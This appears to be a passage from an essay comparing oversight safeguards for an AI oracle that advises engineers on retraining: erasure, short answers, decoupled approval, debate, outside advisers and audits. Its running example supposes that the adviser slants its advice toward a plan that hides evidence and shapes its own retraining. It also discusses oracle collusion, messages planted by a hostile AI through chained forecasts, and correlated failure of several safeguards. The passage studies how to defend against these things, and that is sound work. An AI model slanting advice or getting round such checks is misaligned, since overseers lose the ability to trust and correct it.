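- Preparing the records for an outside adviser takes one hour per decision.
- In a debate, a second adviser writes one critique, which takes another hour to read and check.
- Auditors repeat the full study for one decision in ten.

Under these assumptions, the decisions would take 40,000 hours without an adviser and 1,000 hours with one adviser and no safeguard. The table compares each safeguard with that single adviser. The last two columns follow from the assumptions, while the accuracy figures come from experiments on other tasks.

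| Safeguard | Questions lost | Measured effect on accuracy | Decisions delayed by a week (assumed) | Change in engineer-hours (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Those nobody can score later | Published profits missed by 30% of the unread profit in the 26-company simulation | 10 | +390 |
| Short answers | Anything off the list, and all requests for reasons | 0.9 to 6.6 points lost by open-weight models in Lee and colleagues' tests | 0 | −900 |
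| Decoupled approval | None | True score of 13.7, against 14.8 with secure rewards, in Uesato and colleagues' game | 0 | +500 |
| Outside adviser | Those needing records the developer won't share | No direct measurement | 0 | +1,000 |
| Debate | None | From 0.2 points lost to 15.7 gained in Elasky and colleagues' tests | 0 | +1,000 |
| Auditing one in ten | None | No direct measurement | 0, or 100 if engineers wait for the audit | +4,000 |

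Erasure yields ten scored cases but leaves ten decisions without advice. With the short list, the oracle makes 1,000 choices and gives no reasons for them. This saves reading time, but scoring every choice against a random alternative would take 1,000 additional retraining runs, one per choice. The choices also add up to 3,000 bits over the year, so the oracle's reward still has to be episodic.

Audits add the most work, with 100 independent reviews. But even with audits, the total is 5,000 hours, an eighth of what the engineers would spend without an adviser.

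Erasure seems to take far fewer hours than auditing mainly because of the assumed rates. Erasing one answer in ten would add 3,900 hours, almost as much as auditing one in ten, because either way engineers study 100 cases without seeing the AI's answer. Unlike an audit, an erasure takes the advice away from the people making the decision, but it also produces a case that can train the oracle.

### Frequent and reversible, or rare and irreversible

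Whether a check is worth 40 hours depends on the cost of a wrong choice. Let s be the chance that a recommendation is slanted and r the chance that a full study reveals it. Let L be the loss, in engineer-hours, if the engineers follow slanted advice. A study before acting pays for itself when

s · r · L > 40.

If s is 0.05 and r is 0.5 (both assumptions), L must exceed 1,600 hours, so a mistake that engineers can undo in 80 hours doesn't justify a study. A mistake that takes 100,000 hours to undo would justify six separate studies, provided the reviewers don't share blind spots. The sixth would save about 78 hours on average, and a seventh would save slightly less than the 40 hours it takes.

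| Rank | 1,000 reversible decisions a year | One irreversible decision a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short answers | Full independent review before acting |
| 2 | Erasure | Outside adviser |
| 3 | Decoupled approval | Debate |
| 4 | Outside adviser | Short answers |
| 5 | Debate | Decoupled approval |
| 6 | Auditing one in ten | Erasure |

The first ranking is by assumed hours, with outside advice and debate tied. The second is a judgement of how much each safeguard can help with a single decision. An oracle that answers one question a year, with a 1 per cent erasure rate, would be scored about once a century. Decoupled approval also needs many cases to learn from. A review, an outside opinion or a critique can help the first time anyone uses it.

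*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes the same distinction. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one works only where unacceptable harm would take many bad actions, because developers can then keep the system's error rate steady by continuing to train it during use. If one action could cause such harm, they can't rely on this, and a system might have behaved well only while it was in training. The paper suggests that developers might instead apply similar techniques to candidate actions before anyone carries them out.

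It would be sensible to treat the decision to retrain as irreversible, even though the developer can keep a copy of the old model. The engineers will restore that copy only if they discover that Plan 5 failed, and Plan 5 removes the evidence they would need.

Small decisions also need some safeguards. The essay *low stakes alignment* describes a world where no single decision matters much, but conditions deteriorate through many small changes that people don't understand.

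### Short answers with erasure

An entry in *Contest* combines the two oracle designs to get longer advice without trusting any single long message. The oracle picks an answer o from the permitted list, L. After an erasure, the overseers draw an option l at random from the same list, try it and work out its ordinary reward, R(l). The oracle's reward is then

R′(o) = R(l) if o = l, and −∞ otherwise.

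Taken literally, the infinite penalty ruins the scheme. With eight plans, the random draw differs from the oracle's choice seven times in eight, so every answer has an expected reward of −∞ and none is better than another. A finite penalty c fixes this. The expected reward after an erasure becomes

R(o)/8 − 7c/8,

and the second term is the same for every answer, so the oracle does best by naming the plan with the highest R. With no penalty at all, and the rank-based rewards from the earlier example, naming Plan 2 earns 0.125 on average and naming Plan 5 earns about 0.036.

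The entry's author says that one such oracle is no safer than an ordinary low-bandwidth oracle, but people almost never have to score it. They can therefore consult several in sequence, reading each answer before asking for the next, and stop at the first erasure. In the author's example, each oracle gives one piece of advice on designing a better processor. If an erasure occurs, engineers build a processor from the advice received so far, and its performance determines the score.

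Stopping after an erasure is essential, because later answers would otherwise affect the outcome used to score the erased oracle. Erasure also removes the motive for the collusion that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe, because an oracle receives no reward when people read its answer.

With a 1 per cent erasure rate, ten oracles deliver all ten answers with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If each oracle chooses from a list of eight answers, each answer carries three bits, for a total of 30 bits of advice. A hundred oracles would deliver all their answers only about 37 per cent of the time, so longer advice requires rarer erasures, which leave even fewer scored cases. Those cases also provide little information, because ten erasures produce only about one match between the oracle's choice and the random draw.

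Each oracle is also scored as if no more advice will follow. In a repair with several steps, an oracle would therefore recommend the step that works best if the engineers finish the job themselves, even if another step would allow a better repair later.

Another commenter found a problem with oracles whose prediction periods overlap. One oracle may forecast what people will write next month, and those people may by then be reading another oracle's forecast for the following month. A chain of such forecasts could carry a message back from much further in the future, including one planted by a hostile AI. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports a $150 award for this discovery and no award for the sequential proposal.

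The discussion also produced a remedy, which is for the overseers to stop using oracles after an erasure for the period the erased forecast would have covered. If the developer with 1,000 decisions makes 20 a week and each forecast covers one week, about 175 decisions a year would go without advice, instead of 10. The added work would rise from 390 hours to about 6,800, more than the audits take. The hostile-AI scenario is too speculative to justify this much extra work for routine decisions.

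### Opponents from different laboratories

If the advisers in a debate are copies of the coding model, both may prefer Plan 5. Using models from different laboratories makes a shared stake in the outcome less likely, but it does less to prevent shared mistakes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. If n equally good advisers have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

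n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers would. For these three models, that comes to about 1.2. This probably exaggerates their shared bias, because the outcome itself is part of every error. If two careful forecasters each give a 30 per cent chance to an event that then happens, they have the same error, even if neither reasoned badly.

Studies of questions with known answers avoid that difficulty and still find shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Choosing an opponent from another laboratory therefore helps, but the benefit may be smaller if both models are highly capable.

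Voting can't reliably recover the right answer from such a group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the models had the right answer. Debate could do better than a vote because a lone dissenter can present evidence, but only if the engineers can recognise that the dissenter is right.

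*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from testing 48 AI-written versions of the same program on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. But majority votes among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This result is compatible with the law study's because Ron and colleagues compared votes with the average single program, while the law study compared them with the best single model. Engineers who don't know which adviser is best can still gain from consulting several.

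### Safeguards that interfere with each other

Debate conflicts with a narrow channel because the advisers need free text to argue. Two 300-word arguments could carry 6,000 bits, 2,000 times as many as a plan number. As a partial solution, each adviser could name one plan and point to three of 1,024 records. Each message would take 33 bits and give the engineers records to check, but neither adviser could explain why a record matters.

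Debate can also undermine an erasure. If the engineers hold a debate after the oracle's answer is erased, the oracle does best by predicting what they will choose after hearing the debate. Auditing with a disguised copy of the case causes the same problem, because the engineers may read a second answer after the first is erased.

Making one random draw per decision, the remedy for repeated questions, avoids both conflicts. If the draw leaves the answers intact, the engineers can read them, hold a debate and ask again in disguise, because the oracle earns nothing in that case. If the draw erases the answers, the engineers can still hold the debate between recording their own choice and carrying out the plan, because the score depends only on the recorded choice. However, people who know they can revise a choice may study it less carefully.

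Erased cases can also serve as blind audits without extra work for people, because the engineers have already studied them without seeing the answer. A program could report how often the sealed answers were milder than the engineers' choices without showing anyone an individual answer.

Training methods can be harder to combine. Dung and Mai note that standard training on human feedback combines easily with several other techniques because it is applied to a model that already has most of its abilities. Debate, however, assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Bengio and colleagues' proposal for a non-agentic predictor requires new architectures and training methods, and nobody knows yet how well it would combine with the usual ones.

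### When every layer fails for the same reason

Developers often justify using several imperfect safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10 per cent of cases if they always fail together.

A persuaded overseer can produce a result close to the second case. Suppose the engineers use a debate, an approval score and an audit, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time, and half of those failures occur because the people judging have already accepted the argument for Plan 5. All three safeguards then fail together about 5 per cent of the time, instead of the 0.1 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Adding seven more safeguards with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 5 per cent.

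The table shows how three possible causes would affect the six safeguards.

| Safeguard | Engineers already hope for Plan 5 | Adviser cares about later tasks | No test reveals what Plan 5 leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Partly exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Short answers | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Decoupled approval | Exposed | Partly exposed | Exposed |
| Outside adviser | Exposed | Partly exposed | Exposed |
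| Debate | Partly exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Audit | Partly exposed | Partly exposed | Exposed |

These entries assume that the engineers score all advice except the oracle's erased forecasts, and that the auditors come from another team. The engineers' hopes only partly affect erasure, because three months of study may correct those hopes. The last column shows the most serious problem, because no combination of the six safeguards protects against a fault that nobody can detect.

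Dung and Mai made a similar comparison, which they call exploratory, of seven alignment techniques and seven causes of failure. In their comparison, the techniques that take few resources to add to current training share almost all their weaknesses, while those with different weaknesses take more. The same is roughly true here. Short answers save the most time and are exposed to all three causes, while audits take the most resources and are among the least exposed. A developer that already uses two or three of these safeguards would probably gain more from reviewers who don't share the deadline, or from a better test for the model's remaining aim, than from another safeguard that relies on the same engineers.
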